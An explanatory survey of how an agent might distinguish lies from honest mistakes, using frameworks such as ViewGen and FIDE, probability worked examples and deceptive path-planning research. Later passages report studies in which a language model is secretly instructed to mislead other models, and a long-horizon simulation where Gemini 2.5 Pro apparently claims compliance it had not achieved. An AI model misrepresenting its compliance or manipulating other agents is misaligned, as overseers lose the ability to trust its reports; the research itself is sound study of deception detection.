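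Some evidence does not support a special role for nested beliefs. Bosco and Gabbatore (2017), in *Sincere, Deceitful, and Ironic Communicative Acts ...*, found no specific role for second-order reasoning about other minds in children's handling of these acts. Nakassis and Snedeker (2002) warn against treating the logical difference between irony and deception as a description of how people understand irony. Adults can sometimes interpret an ironic remark as quickly as a literal one, which would be surprising if they always worked through several levels of belief.

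Katsos and Kissine review experiments by Gaétan Deliens and colleagues suggesting that people use more than one method. In one experiment, participants used a person's reply, which might be ironic, to work out which of two things that person wanted. Information about the person's preferences made participants more accurate but slower. An ironic tone of voice or facial expression made them faster, but tone did not improve their accuracy and facial expressions reduced it.

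In another experiment, participants judged whether someone listening to a voicemail would take it as ironic. In one story, a good student panics in an exam and can't understand most of the questions, then leaves a friend a message saying the exam went smoothly. The friend had predicted that she would do well and doesn't know about the panic, so he has no reason to think the message is ironic. Participants under time pressure still tended to judge that he would take it as ironic, because they failed to set aside what they knew and he didn't.

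## How much does a possible motive tell the agent?

The methods described so far depend on what David believes. The agent often doesn't know this, but it may have a better idea of what he wants. If David has complained all week about taking Mark's calls, the agent can see what he would gain by saying "Mark isn't here", even if it can't tell whether he thinks Mark is in.

Will Bridewell, a computer scientist, and Alistair Isaac, a philosopher, made such gains central to their account of deception in *Recognizing Deception* (2011). They proposed that an agent should look for a contradiction in what it has come to believe, together with an ulterior motive that could explain the contradiction.

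### A headache and two painkillers

In their main example, a patient arrives at an emergency department with a terrible headache. The physician asks if he has tried a painkiller such as Tylenol. He replies that he is allergic to Tylenol and that Vicodin really helped last time. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol). Vicodin also contains acetaminophen, so anyone allergic to Tylenol should be allergic to Vicodin too. Vicodin's other ingredient is hydrocodone, a controlled narcotic.

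Bridewell and Isaac represent the physician's mind with an extension of ViewGen. Each person's model has separate compartments for beliefs, goals and intentions, and each item carries a tag that records where it came from. A physician who trusts the patient completely puts his statements straight into her own beliefs:

1. She believes that he has a headache and is allergic to Tylenol, and she adopts the goal of treating him.
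2. She believes that Vicodin works for him, and intends to give it to him.
3. She infers from the shared ingredient that he is allergic to Vicodin, which contradicts her belief that it works for him.

She could play safe and suggest ibuprofen. But she has no separate model of the patient, so she can't represent him as having lied.

If the physician is sceptical, perhaps because a nurse has warned her about the patient, she stores each of his statements as something he wants her to believe. She stores his first remark as goal(Patient, bel(Physician, P)), where P stands for "the patient has a headache". She can work out what would follow from his statements without believing any of them.

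Most people are neither so trusting nor so sceptical. They take others at their word until something goes wrong, and Bridewell and Isaac wanted their framework to represent this change. The contradiction prompts the trusting physician to revise her beliefs. She could drop one of them, change the prescription, or treat the patient's statements as lies. To choose, she considers whether his request could serve a goal unrelated to the one he stated. Vicodin relieves pain, as Tylenol does, but its narcotic can also intoxicate him. Since she has found both a contradiction and a possible ulterior motive, she becomes suspicious:

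1. She moves everything that rests on the patient's word out of her own beliefs and into her model of what he wants her to believe. Her intention to give him Vicodin goes with it. Her goal of treating him stays, because it comes from her role and not from anything he said.
2. She ascribes the ulterior motive to him: goal(Patient, intoxicated).
3. She concludes that he is seeking drugs, and decides to recommend a rehabilitation clinic as a way of treating him.

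ViewGen's hearer can recognise an attempt to deceive only if it already has evidence of what the speaker believes. This physician had no such evidence, but she began to suspect the patient because his statements were inconsistent and he had something to gain.

The contradiction is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it suggests that the patient doesn't know what Vicodin contains, which could be true whether or not he is lying. An addict who did know would claim to be allergic to ibuprofen instead, and the physician would find no contradiction. An honest patient could say the same thing as the liar if he once got a rash after taking Tylenol and has never read a Vicodin label. Pollack's method for explaining mistakes would easily produce this explanation, because it only requires the patient to be unaware of one ingredient.

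Real physicians seem slower to reach a conclusion. In *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*, 192 physicians watched a filmed patient with symptoms of sciatica. Of the half who saw the patient ask for oxycodone, a narcotic, by name, 21% listed drug seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% of the half who saw the patient ask only for help with back pain. The 23 physicians who suspected drug seeking were more likely than the others to ask about past substance abuse, but about as likely to prescribe a narcotic (61%, compared with 60% of the others). Because this group was so small, the study could have missed a moderate difference in prescribing. Still, many of these physicians evidently responded to their suspicion by asking another question rather than refusing treatment.

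### When the physician finds no motive

Bridewell and Isaac then change the names of the drugs. The patient says that he is allergic to Advil but that Motrin really helped last time. Both are brands of ibuprofen, so his statements conflict in the same way as before. But neither contains a narcotic, and the physician has no reason to think he wants Motrin for anything except his headache, so she can infer a mistaken belief. He may have misremembered an allergic reaction or confused the two names.

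The two patients behave identically, so the physician reaches different verdicts only because of what she knows about the drugs. If she didn't know that people take Vicodin for pleasure, she would think the first patient was mistaken too. Her failure to find a motive is evidence that there isn't one only if she knows most of the reasons a patient might lie. Bridewell and Isaac acknowledge that it is still difficult to tell false belief from deception.

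Isaac and Bridewell's third case has a contradiction and, apparently, a lie, but no identifiable motive. A mother tells a physician that her daughter has chronic sinus problems and constant headaches, has seen three doctors and has had sinus surgery twice. The physician examines the girl and finds nothing wrong. The mother insists that the girl is ill and asks for an X-ray. The daughter is healthy, and her mother has invented her illnesses for years. Doctors call this fabricated or induced illness, or Münchausen syndrome by proxy. The medical literature suggests motives such as a need for attention or control, but the motive is often unknown. Isaac and Bridewell add that the people who do this don't know the motive themselves.

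The physician keeps the beliefs that her examination supports and moves the mother's claims into a separate model. This isn't yet an accusation, since she would do the same with any two sources that she considered reliable but that disagreed. She reasons from there as follows:

1. The girl is well, and her mother insists that she is ill.
2. The mother wants the physician to order an X-ray.
3. The mother therefore wants an unnecessary test.
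4. Wanting unnecessary tests for a child is a sign of fabricated illness, and a mother who fabricates an illness is deceiving the physician.

With the headache patient, the physician suspected a lie and then diagnosed drug seeking. In this case, she diagnoses drug seeking first and infers the lie from that.

The third step is doubtful. The physician considers the X-ray unnecessary, but a mother who sincerely believes that her daughter is ill would think it necessary, so wanting the X-ray doesn't mean that she wants an unnecessary one. A frightened parent, or one whose child has symptoms that come and go, would also meet the first two conditions. The girl's medical history may make fabrication more likely, but the physician's inference doesn't use it. Bridewell and Isaac note that a false accusation would have serious consequences, and that doctors know from experience that parents don't usually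 invent illnesses.

### Lying, bullshit, paltering and pandering

In FIDE, Isaac and Bridewell's 2014 framework, everyone is assumed to have the goal of honesty by default, and an ulterior motive is any goal that "defeats" it. This covers more than intentions to deceive the hearer. A liar might be trying to fool an eavesdropper instead. Or suppose Pratt tells Jones that Smith won a promotion by flattering the boss. Pratt may want to start a feud between Smith and Jones so that he gets promoted, and giving Jones a false belief would only be a means to that end. A speaker with an ulterior motive may also be telling the truth, as when a patient who wants Vicodin for pleasure really is in severe pain.

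FIDE classifies a statement that the hearer disbelieves by combining the speaker's motive with the speaker's own opinion of the statement. In Isaac and Bridewell's table the speaker utters not(P). The version below reverses this, so that P is Pratt's claim and Jones believes not(P):

| What Jones thinks Pratt believes | Pratt has an ulterior motive | Pratt has no ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|
| not(P) | **Lying:** he knows that Smith earned the promotion, and wants to turn Jones against Smith | **Misspeaking:** he didn't mean to say that |
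| Neither P nor not(P) | **Bullshit:** he wants to seem well informed | **Ignorance:** he is fishing for what Jones knows |
| P | **Paltering:** he uses a true statement to mislead | **False belief:** he misunderstood conversations between Smith and the boss |

A seventh category, pandering, means saying what the hearer wants to hear. It can occur in any row of the table, provided that Pratt has an ulterior motive and Jones thinks that Pratt expects him to agree:

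bel(Jones, bel(Pratt, bel(Jones, P)))

Isaac and Bridewell also give a subtler analysis, in which Pratt thinks Jones wants him to believe P:

bel(Jones, bel(Pratt, goal(Jones, bel(Pratt, P))))

In their example, a politician tells a rally in Detroit that Michigan has beautiful trees. He is pandering if he says so because he thinks the audience wants him to believe it, even if he likes the trees.

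These distinctions affect what the hearer should do next. Jones could offer evidence to a colleague who was mistaken or ignorant, but evidence would be wasted on a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether his story is true. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac describe a used-car salesman who says a car's wheels are in great condition. If he is lying, the wheels are probably bad. If he is bullshitting, the buyer has learned nothing about them. If he is paltering, the wheels are fine, and the buyer should ask about the engine.

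### Two questions and a recipe

According to Isaac and Bridewell, a hearer who disagrees with a statement has two questions to answer:

- Does the speaker have an ulterior motive?
- What does the speaker believe about the statement?

A hearer who has evidence about either the speaker's motive or his grounds for the claim can work out what to check next. If Jones knows that Pratt likes to cause trouble at the office and will lie to do it, he needs to find out only whether Pratt has any grounds for his claim. If Jones knows that Pratt was away all month and can't have heard about the promotion, he needs to find out whether Pratt is trying to draw out information or has some less innocent purpose.

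Isaac and Bridewell combine these questions into a six-step recipe. In paraphrase, the hearer should:

1. Set aside the categories that the context allows it to ignore. For example, bullshit is common at the water cooler but unlikely on the witness stand.
2. Decide how much it needs to know about the speaker's state of mind to choose its next action.
3. Check whether what it already believes about the speaker fits a special rule, such as one for recognising pandering.
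4. Ask whether the speaker has an ulterior motive.
5. Ask what the speaker believes about the statement.
6. If it still can't choose an action, assume an answer to whichever question remains open and return to step 3.

The second step can save a lot of work. An emergency physician may need to know only whether the patient is lying about why he wants Vicodin. A general practitioner may also need to know the motive, because a patient who plans to sell the drug should leave without it, while an addict needs treatment. In David's case, the agent might decide to take a message whether he is lying or mistaken. It would then not need to find out which, at least until it had to decide whether to trust something else he said.

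If the agent does need to know, the recipe may not help. Suppose it has set aside every category except lying and false belief, and has no evidence about David's opinion. He would probably like to avoid another interruption, but the agent doesn't know whether he would lie to avoid one. Both questions are still open at the sixth step. The agent will conclude that David is lying if it assumes he has an ulterior motive, or that he is mistaken if it assumes he believes what he said. The recipe gives no reason to prefer either assumption. ViewGen's two default rules led to the same impasse.

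Neither the 2011 framework nor FIDE has been tested as a lie detector. Bridewell and Isaac listed building the 2011 framework as future work, and FIDE still lacks inference rules. Both papers use examples whose answers Bridewell and Isaac already knew to show that a program could represent a deceptive speaker, but neither shows how often a program that followed the method would be right.

### When the literal words are true

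Paltering doesn't fit neatly into FIDE's table. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, describes an investigator funded by a pharmaceutical company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. This is much the same as what Sakama and colleagues call a half-truth, such as David's "I saw Mark leave at noon".

In each case the speaker believes the literal words and disbelieves what they convey. When Pratt palters, he says that Smith flatters the boss, which he and Jones both believe, but he conveys that flattery won Smith the promotion, which neither believes. If P stands for the literal statement, Jones doesn't disagree with it, so the table doesn't apply. If P stands for the conveyed meaning, Pratt believes not(P), and the table classifies him as a liar. The entry for paltering makes sense only if P stands for the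 conveyed meaning in Jones's belief and the literal meaning in Pratt's. Isaac and Bridewell say that the two meanings must differ in this case, but their table uses a single proposition for both.

A program that used the table as it stands would also misclassify some honest mistakes. Suppose David would lie to avoid a telephone call but sincerely thinks Mark has gone home. David has an ulterior motive and believes P, so the program would classify him as a palterer. It would then look for a truth he was hiding, when it only needed to tell him that Mark came back at two.

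*Reasoning About Deceit* offers a possible solution. Bridewell and Isaac argue that an ulterior motive's role in producing a statement makes it deceptive, whether or not the speaker believes it. If David would have said the same thing without his motive, he isn't deceiving anyone. But the agent can't observe what he would have said if he had nothing to gain.

### Motives that honest speakers share

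Knowing a speaker's incentives can be extremely useful for detecting lies. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (2013), Bond, Howard and colleagues asked 32 students to describe either their favourite or their least favourite high-school course. An instructor told each student that one description, such as claiming to dislike the favourite course, would let them leave at once, while the opposite description would mean watching a clock for another 15 minutes. Half of the students therefore had an incentive to lie and half to tell the truth, and all 32 did what the incentive favoured.

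Other students then watched recordings and judged who was lying. Those who saw and heard only the course descriptions were right 58% of the time, while those who saw only the instructions were right 97% of the time. Accuracy was lower, at 76%, when judges watched the instructions followed by a silent video of the speaker, apparently because many of them gave more weight to the speaker's manner than to the incentive.

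Unlike the dialogue agent, these judges knew the speaker's real opinion as well as the incentive, because the instructions revealed whether the speaker was describing a favourite or a least favourite course. They only had to predict whether the speaker would lie about that opinion. An agent that already knew David's opinion of P could tell a lie from a mistake without knowing his motive.

Liars and truth-tellers also had different incentives, though outside the laboratory they often have the same one. Bond and colleagues give the example of a man on trial for murder who denies the crime. He has an equally strong motive to deny it whether he is guilty or innocent, so his wish to avoid prison doesn't help the jury decide which he is. They add that real incentives are rarely so effective, and that judges often don't know what a suspect's motives are.

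David's motive has the same weakness. Almost anyone who answers a colleague's phone would like the call to be short, including people who sincerely think the colleague is out. Bridewell and Isaac anticipated this objection and wrote that a potential motive is not enough, and that an agent that inferred deception from motive alone would seem paranoid or accusatory. So their physician considers the patient's motives only after she has found a contradiction.

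However, a contradiction is no better than a motive at separating lies from mistakes. When David says that Mark is out, he contradicts what the agent believes, whether he is lying or mistaken. The contradiction shows that either his statement or the agent's belief is false, and the motive shows that he might have had a reason to lie. Even together, they don't show what he believes. They are more informative if the motive is one that an honest speaker probably wouldn't have, such as a promise from Mark to buy lunch for anyone who gets rid of this caller.

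Bridewell and Isaac's later example of a polite lie also depends on evidence about the speaker's beliefs. Will asks his friend Alistair whether he is a great singer, and Alistair tells him that he's the best. Will then auditions for a television talent show, and the judges laugh at him. Alistair may have no ear for music, or he may have lied out of friendship. The friendship gives him a motive for flattery in either case, so the motive doesn't help Will decide which. Will can instead consider whether Alistair shows good taste in music at other times. If he does, he can probably recognise bad singing, which suggests that he lied.

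The example also makes an ulterior motive harder to define. FIDE includes only one norm of conversation, honesty, so Alistair's wish to be kind would count as an ulterior motive. *Reasoning About Deceit* treats politeness as a norm, along with others such as brevity and relevance. Speakers rank these norms and try to satisfy as many as they can, and Bridewell and Isaac use the term "deception proper" only when some other goal outranks all the norms. So whether a program should treat a white lie as deception would depend on which norms its designer listed.

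If the hearer can't infer an ulterior motive, Bridewell and Isaac suggest treating the conflict as an ordinary disagreement. The hearer can ask for clarification, offer evidence, or find out whether the speaker ranks norms differently. The second part of *Reasoning About Deceit* illustrates the last possibility with siblings who quarrel over the size of the crowd at a presidential inauguration. Statistics don't settle the quarrel because the brother puts loyalty to his political side above a single fact. His sister would be wrong to conclude that he was lying just because he wouldn't give way.

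This advice is sensible for most disagreements but would fail in the case of the invented illness, where the physician can't identify the mother's motive. If the physician responded only with explanations and requests for clarification, the mother could go on deceiving her. In 2011 Bridewell and Isaac suggested that an agent might respond intelligently if it knew only that some ulterior motive existed. They didn't explain how the agent could know this without already having reason to think the speaker was lying.

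### Correcting for a known motive

A hearer who knows what a speaker wants can sometimes estimate the truth without deciding whether the speaker is lying. *Inferring truth from lies* (Oey and Vul, 2022) gives the example of a friend who is always late and promises to arrive in five minutes. People who know that the friend wants to seem punctual can expect a longer wait. Oey and Vul argue that hearers can make such corrections if they know the speaker's goal and if bigger lies are worse for the speaker than smaller ones.

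They tested this with a game. On each turn, the sender drew 100 red and blue marbles from a virtual jar and showed the judge a picture of them. The sender could first change the colours of some marbles by clicking on them. The judge saw the altered picture and guessed how many red marbles the sender had really drawn. Judges scored best by guessing accurately, while senders scored by misleading them in one direction. Oey and Vul varied two things between participants:

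- **Goal:** some senders wanted the judge to guess too high, and others wanted the judge to guess too low.
- **Cost:** for some senders, each change of colour took one click. For others, the first change took one click, the second took two, and so on, so that changing four marbles took ten clicks.

Oey and Vul analysed results from 131 students, who each played 100 turns against a computer, alternating between the two roles. As senders, the students changed about 7.4 marbles on average when lying was cheap and about 2.5 when it was expensive.

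As judges, the students corrected in the right direction. They guessed about seven marbles below the reported number when the sender wanted a high guess, and about six above it when the sender wanted a low one. They also corrected by about four marbles more when they thought the sender had little to lose by lying. They couldn't have learned this from the computer, which lied by an average of five marbles however much it had to lose and gave no feedback on individual turns. Many of them seem to have used themselves as a guide, because students who told bigger lies as senders also made bigger corrections as judges. How much the students lied explained 32% of the variation in their corrections, after Oey and Vul had allowed for the sender's goal and how much the sender had to lose.

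The experiment doesn't show that people can detect a lie from its motive. The judges knew from the instructions what the sender was trying to do, so they had reason to be suspicious from the start. The senders also knew how many marbles they had drawn, so none of them could be honestly mistaken. A judge who applied the same correction to a sincere report would have made their own estimate less accurate.

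The method also requires a statement that can be wrong by degrees. If David says "Mark will be back in an hour" and the agent knows he wants it to stop calling, the agent can guess Mark will be back sooner. But "Mark isn't here" is either true or false, so the agent can only give it less weight.

A model by the psychologist Kerem Oktar and colleagues describes how much less. FIDE treats a motive as something that either defeats honesty or doesn't. Oktar's model instead assumes that speakers choose what to say by weighing their own gain against the listener's:

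λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain)

The weight λ represents the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a speaker who is entirely selfish to 1 for one who cares only about the listener. The listener considers what a speaker with a given λ and incentive would probably say, and discounts the advice accordingly. In this model an honest speaker can have a motive, but it matters less the more the speaker cares about the listener.

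Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, used Oktar's model to test whether language models make similar allowances. They gave the language models recommendations about finance, property and medicine from people who varied in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to gain. Models that answered without extended reasoning discounted the advice much as people do, with correlations above 0.9. Their judgements of products in 300 sponsored YouTube advertisements matched the predictions of Oktar's model much less closely, with correlations below 0.2. Wu and colleagues think this was partly because the extra detail in the advertisements distracted the language models from the speaker's incentives. A prompt that drew attention to those incentives improved the results.

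Making an agent more suspicious has a drawback, which Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) measured in *Under the Influence*. They gave six frontier language models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that included malicious ones, choosing the best deal from listings that included a scam, and choosing a code change that fixed a security flaw. A second model, secretly instructed either to help or to mislead, offered advice. Misleading advice lowered the average success rate by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9.

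The researchers then added a warning that the advice might be helpful or manipulative. With the warning, the models regained 18.1 of the points they had lost to misleading advice, but they lost 15.6 points when the advice was good, which was most of what good advice had gained them. The warning raised a possible bad motive without any evidence that this particular adviser had one, and the models discounted honest advice too.

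Robinson and colleagues had more success with a method that resembles the sceptical physician's separate compartment. One copy of the model extracts the recommended action from the advice. A second copy, which never sees the advice, judges how well that action would serve the task, and a third chooses an action without the advice. A formula combines the results with a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness. This method recovered 36.4 points under misleading advice, twice as many as the warning did, but lost 17.2 points when the advice was good. It works because the models can evaluate the recommended action for themselves. An agent that already believes Mark is in can judge David's statement in the same way, but it would learn only that it disagrees with him.

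## Why is genuine deception hard to recognise from keyhole evidence alone?

Lee and Wilks conceded that their definition of deception is too strict for most real cases, because it requires beliefs about the speaker that the hearer usually lacks. They classed recognising deception as keyhole recognition, since the speaker doesn't intend the hearer to recognise the deception and does nothing to help.

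Speakers tend to lie when the hearer lacks evidence, because David has a reason to lie only if he thinks the agent doesn't know his real opinion. ViewGen's deception rule therefore mostly detects speakers who have misjudged what the hearer knows, as when David wrongly thinks his microphone is off. If he judges correctly, the agent has no evidence to block the assumption that he believes what he said. Perrault's default rules had the same consequence, since an unrecognised lie left the hearer with the same beliefs as a true report.

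### What a hidden plan takes away

A cooperative speaker designs an utterance so that the hearer can recognise its purpose. Someone who wants to know the brand of a robot's watch and asks "Do you have a watch?" will add a few words if the robot seems likely to tell the time instead. The hearer can therefore learn from what the speaker leaves out. If David says only "Mark isn't here", the obvious purpose is probably the right one, because otherwise he would have said more.

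This reasoning fails if David wants to hide his purpose. He too expects the agent to settle on the obvious reading, and may have chosen his words for that reason. In that case, how easily the agent finds an innocent purpose is no evidence that David has that purpose.

The agent's list of possible goals is also less reliable when the speaker is deceptive. ViewGen takes its candidates from stereotypes, which may not cover an unusual goal. A cooperative speaker has a reason to mention such a goal, but a deceiver has a reason to keep quiet about it, so the goal that explains his remark may be missing from the list.

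Researchers now often treat deceptive speakers separately. In their conference tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) use "adversarial recognition" for actors who are hostile to the inference, and separate it from keyhole recognition. Someone who doesn't know they are being watched leaves accidental traces, some of which will fit one plan and not another. A careful liar removes such traces or leaves misleading ones, so the agent has less evidence, and what remains may be what the liar wanted it to see.

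### The odds of a lie

Suppose the agent is sure that Mark is in, and so is sure of not(P), when David says P. Leave aside jokes, and the possibility that David has no opinion. Either he believes not(P) and is lying, or he believes P and is mistaken. To compare these explanations, the agent can give each one a weight, which is the probability that David holds the belief multiplied by the probability that he would say P if he held it:

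- **Lie:** Pr(David believes not(P)) × Pr(he says P, given that he believes not(P))
- **Mistake:** Pr(David believes P) × Pr(he says P, given that he believes P)

The odds of a lie rather than a mistake are the lie's weight divided by the mistake's. The chance of a lie is its weight divided by the sum of both weights.

In an example with invented numbers, David says that Mark is out, but the agent knows that Mark is in. David sits near Mark, so before David spoke, the agent thought there was a 0.8 chance that he knew Mark was in and a 0.2 chance that he thought Mark was out. David seldom lies, so the chance of his saying that Mark is out is only 0.05 if he knows Mark is in, compared with 0.9 if he thinks Mark is out. The lie has a weight of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the mistake has a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the chance of a lie is 0.04 ÷ 0.22, or about 18%. The agent should conclude that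 a mistake is more likely, even though it had good reason to think David knew where Mark was.

The table shows how the result changes with what the agent knows about David.

| What the agent knows | Believes not(P) | Would say P if so | Believes P | Would say P if so | Chance of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David sits near Mark and seldom lies | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |
| He also has a strong motive to lie | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 69% |
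| He has no special motive and works on another floor | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2% |
| He has no special motive, but was talking to Mark a minute ago | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 85% |

ViewGen's standard deception case is an extreme version of the last row. The agent is certain that David believes not(P), which rules out a mistake and makes the chance of a lie 100%.

A motive can make a lie much more likely, but there is usually a limit. Suppose David is so keen to end the call that he would say "Mark isn't here" whatever he believed. He is then equally likely to say it whether or not he believes it, so the two probabilities cancel out and the chance of a lie is 80%, which is the chance that he knew Mark was in. The murder defendant described by Bond and colleagues is in the same position. To get above 80%, the agent needs better evidence that David knows where Mark is, or a remark that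 a liar would be more likely to make than an honest colleague. Announcing that Mark is out before anyone has asked for him might be such a remark.

Most of what David does will be less informative. Suppose he adds "I saw him leave at noon", and that a liar and a mistaken speaker would each add this 30% of the time. Both weights shrink by the same factor, to 0.012 and 0.054, so the chance of a lie is still 18%. Ten more such observations would leave it at 18%. If a liar were twice as likely as a mistaken speaker to add the remark, the chance would rise to 31%. To be 95% sure of a lie, the agent would need evidence that a liar would be roughly 85 times as likely to produce as a mistaken speaker. A careful liar will try to behave as a mistaken person would, which keeps the ratio of these two likelihoods close to one.

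The agent also has to estimate the probabilities it uses, and the result is sensitive to them. If David would lie 15% of the time instead of 5%, the chance of a lie in the first row rises from 18% to 40%. The natural source for his rate of lying is his record, but the agent can count only the lies it has caught. Any lie that it took for a mistake makes David look more honest than he is, which lowers the agent's estimate of the chance that he is lying next time.

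### Deceptions that take several utterances

Lee and Wilks recognised that sophisticated deception involves more than breaking the conditions of one speech act. A speaker may establish a claim early so that a later lie seems sincere, or take control of the conversation and lead it away from the subject that matters.

Suppose that when the agent first rings, David says "Mark told me he was going home after lunch." The agent has no opinion about Mark's plans, so it ascribes this belief to David. By the time it rings again at three, it has learned that Mark is in, but David says "Mark isn't here." David's earlier statement gave the agent evidence that David thinks Mark went home, which makes this Lee and Wilks's standard case of a mistake.

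The earlier remark might lead the agent to raise the probability that David thinks Mark is out from 0.2 to 0.9. The lie now has a weight of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and the mistake has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance of a lie falls from 18% to under 1%. The agent wrongly treats the earlier remark as independent evidence of what David believes. It should estimate how likely a liar would be to make both remarks. If a liar would make the earlier remark to set up the lie as readily as a sincere colleague would mention Mark's plans, that remark shouldn't reduce the agent's suspicion.

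A change of subject is even harder to test. The agent asks when Mark will be free, and David says "Is this about the invoice? I can help with that." Both the question and the offer may be sincere. ViewGen's rule depends on a condition that the speaker has communicated fraudulently, and there isn't one here. Over the whole conversation, the agent might notice that it has asked about Mark twice without getting an answer, but a helpful colleague who happened to know about the invoice would have said the same thing as David.

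Comparing utterances can expose a careless deceiver, as when the emergency physician noticed that an allergy to Tylenol didn't fit with a request for Vicodin. But someone who prepares a lie carefully will make the statements agree.

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more deception an auditor finds when it sees more of an interaction. In the simulation, one language model worked through 14 consulting tasks for a start-up company while a second supervised it. Random events put pressure on the first model. In one, investors threatened to withdraw money unless they got a report within two weeks. A third model then audited the record for deception. When it could read the whole record up to the point it was judging, it found 7.1% more instances than when it saw only the step right after each event. Up to 12.6% of the extra instances were subtle omissions or misrepresentations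 that came several turns after the event.

The modest gain suggests that most of what the auditor counted as deception was visible in a single step. It doesn't show how many of the extra instances were really deceptive, because the comparison counts the auditor's own verdicts. In one case that Xu and colleagues describe, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give a round number when it cited a document. The model kept failing to do this, then reported that it had "internalized the requirements" while still citing documents incorrectly. Xu and colleagues interpret this as an intent to misrepresent its compliance. The repeated warnings make an innocent error less likely, but a model that mistakenly believed its citations were correct would have reported the same thing.

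### Detours as a clue

Both deceptive and honest speakers take detours. A hidden purpose can lengthen a plan, and ViewGen explains a detour by looking for an extra goal. But people also take detours to be polite, to avoid embarrassing subjects, or because they don't know the shortest way to get what they want. A detour makes deception more likely only if liars take that kind of detour more often than honest people do.

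A lie can also be the shortest plan. If Mark is in but doesn't want to speak to this caller, David has to explain the situation, apologise and suggest another time if he tells the truth, but he can end the call just by saying "Mark isn't here". An agent that looked only for needless steps would be more likely to flag the honest explanation as deceptive than the lie.

Research on physical movement gives some idea of how small a detour can be. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, studied an observer who watches someone cross a map and tries to work out which of several destinations they are heading for. Their observer sees every step, considers all the destinations equally likely at the start, and assumes that people take efficient routes. For each destination, it calculates:

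(distance remaining from the current position) − (distance from the starting point)

The destination with the lowest result is the most likely. If one destination was 10 minutes away and is now 4, its result is −6. If another was 12 minutes away and is now 7, its result is −5, so the first is more likely.

Masters and Sardina call a step deceptive if the real destination is no more probable than some other one. The last such step on a route is its "last deceptive point". They also worked out how close to the real destination this point can be. Let *a* be the distance from the start to the real destination, *b* the distance from the start to another destination, and *c* the distance between the two destinations. No deceptive step can occur closer to the real destination than:

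(*c* + *a* − *b*) ÷ 2

If two destinations are each 10 minutes from the start and 6 minutes apart, the observer may be unable to pick out the real one until the traveller is 3 minutes away from it, having covered seven-tenths of the distance. With more than two destinations, the same calculation is made for the real destination and each alternative, and the smallest result sets the limit.

Masters and Sardina tested this on 50 problems set on video-game maps. Even the shortest routes, which a planner had chosen with no attempt to deceive, often fitted another destination. By their definition, 40% of these routes were still deceptive halfway to the zone in which the real destination must stand out, and 22% still were nine-tenths of the way there. Routes that stayed ambiguous all the way to that zone were on average only about 15% longer than the shortest ones, while routes that went to a false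 destination first were 74% longer. An observer who waited for an obvious detour would notice the routes that went to a false destination but could easily miss the ambiguous ones.

A person's behaviour after reaching a supposed destination can reveal more. Masters and Sardina point out that a human observer who sees a traveller arrive somewhere and keep going knows at once that it wasn't the real destination. Their automated observer can't detect this because it uses only the current position and ignores the route. A dialogue agent could watch for similar behaviour in conversation. If it offers to take a message, and David then asks which other people it has been trying to reach, taking a message was probably not all he wanted.

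The comparison with conversation has limits. On a map, the observer can measure distances and eventually sees where the traveller stops. The agent can't measure how far David's remarks are from each possible goal in this way, and it may never learn which goal he had. Masters and Sardina also assumed an observer who doesn't expect deception, which they considered reasonable for a first encounter but not for repeated ones.

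### When an early impression persists

In that model, an observer who sees everything eventually gets the right answer. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) showed that this depends on how the observer handles its earlier conclusions. In the paper's example, someone wanders across a grid towards one of six destinations. The usual method starts afresh at each step, with all the destinations equally likely, and identifies the right one by the end. When the probabilities from each step were instead used as the starting point for the next, the observer still favoured a wrong destination after the walker had arrived at the right one, even though it had seen every step.

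The method's cost calculation covers the whole route so far, so an observer who carries each result forward into the next calculation counts the early steps again each time. Masters and colleagues describe this repeated counting as a potentially erroneous but predictable feature of human reasoning, and suggest it may explain why people in an earlier experiment committed to a goal too soon and stuck with it too long. They also modelled observers who overlook some events and forget others.

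A dialogue agent could make the same error with David. Suppose he says that Mark is going home, and the agent concludes from this that he is honest but badly informed. If the agent then treats its conclusion and the remark as separate evidence, it counts the remark twice. Each time it does this, the conclusion becomes harder to overturn, although David has told it nothing new.

One remedy is to use other kinds of evidence, such as gaze. In *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents Through Planning and Gaze*, Le et al. (2021) combined people's actions with where they were looking. They tested their models on 30 people playing a navigation game and 40 playing the board game *Ticket to Ride*, and one model gave promising results in both studies compared with the previous best. People may find it harder to control their eyes than their moves. An agent on the telephone can't see David's eyes,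 but it can ask him questions, which an observer at a keyhole can't do. A question will help only if a liar would probably answer it differently from someone who was mistaken.

### When the hearer has the wrong model of the speaker

The odds that David was lying depended on two guesses, one about how often he would say P if he believed it and one about how often he would say it if he didn't. Both are guesses about his policy, which is his rule for choosing what to say in each situation. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a listener whose beliefs depend explicitly on its model of the speaker's policy.

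Abdulhai and colleagues model a listener that assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. After each utterance, the listener multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the speaker would have said this in that state, then rescales the results so they add up to one. It can't observe the speaker's real policy, so it uses its own model of that policy to estimate this chance. They assume the listener is "naïve", meaning it believes that anything the speaker states is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small.

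Suppose the agent is 90% sure that Mark is in when David says that he is out. The effect of this remark depends entirely on what the agent assumes about David:

| The agent's model of David | Says "out" if Mark is out | Says "out" if Mark is in | Belief that Mark is in, after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, with ε = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 32% |
| He tells every caller the same thing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |
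| He usually says the opposite of the truth | 0.2 | 0.8 | 97% |

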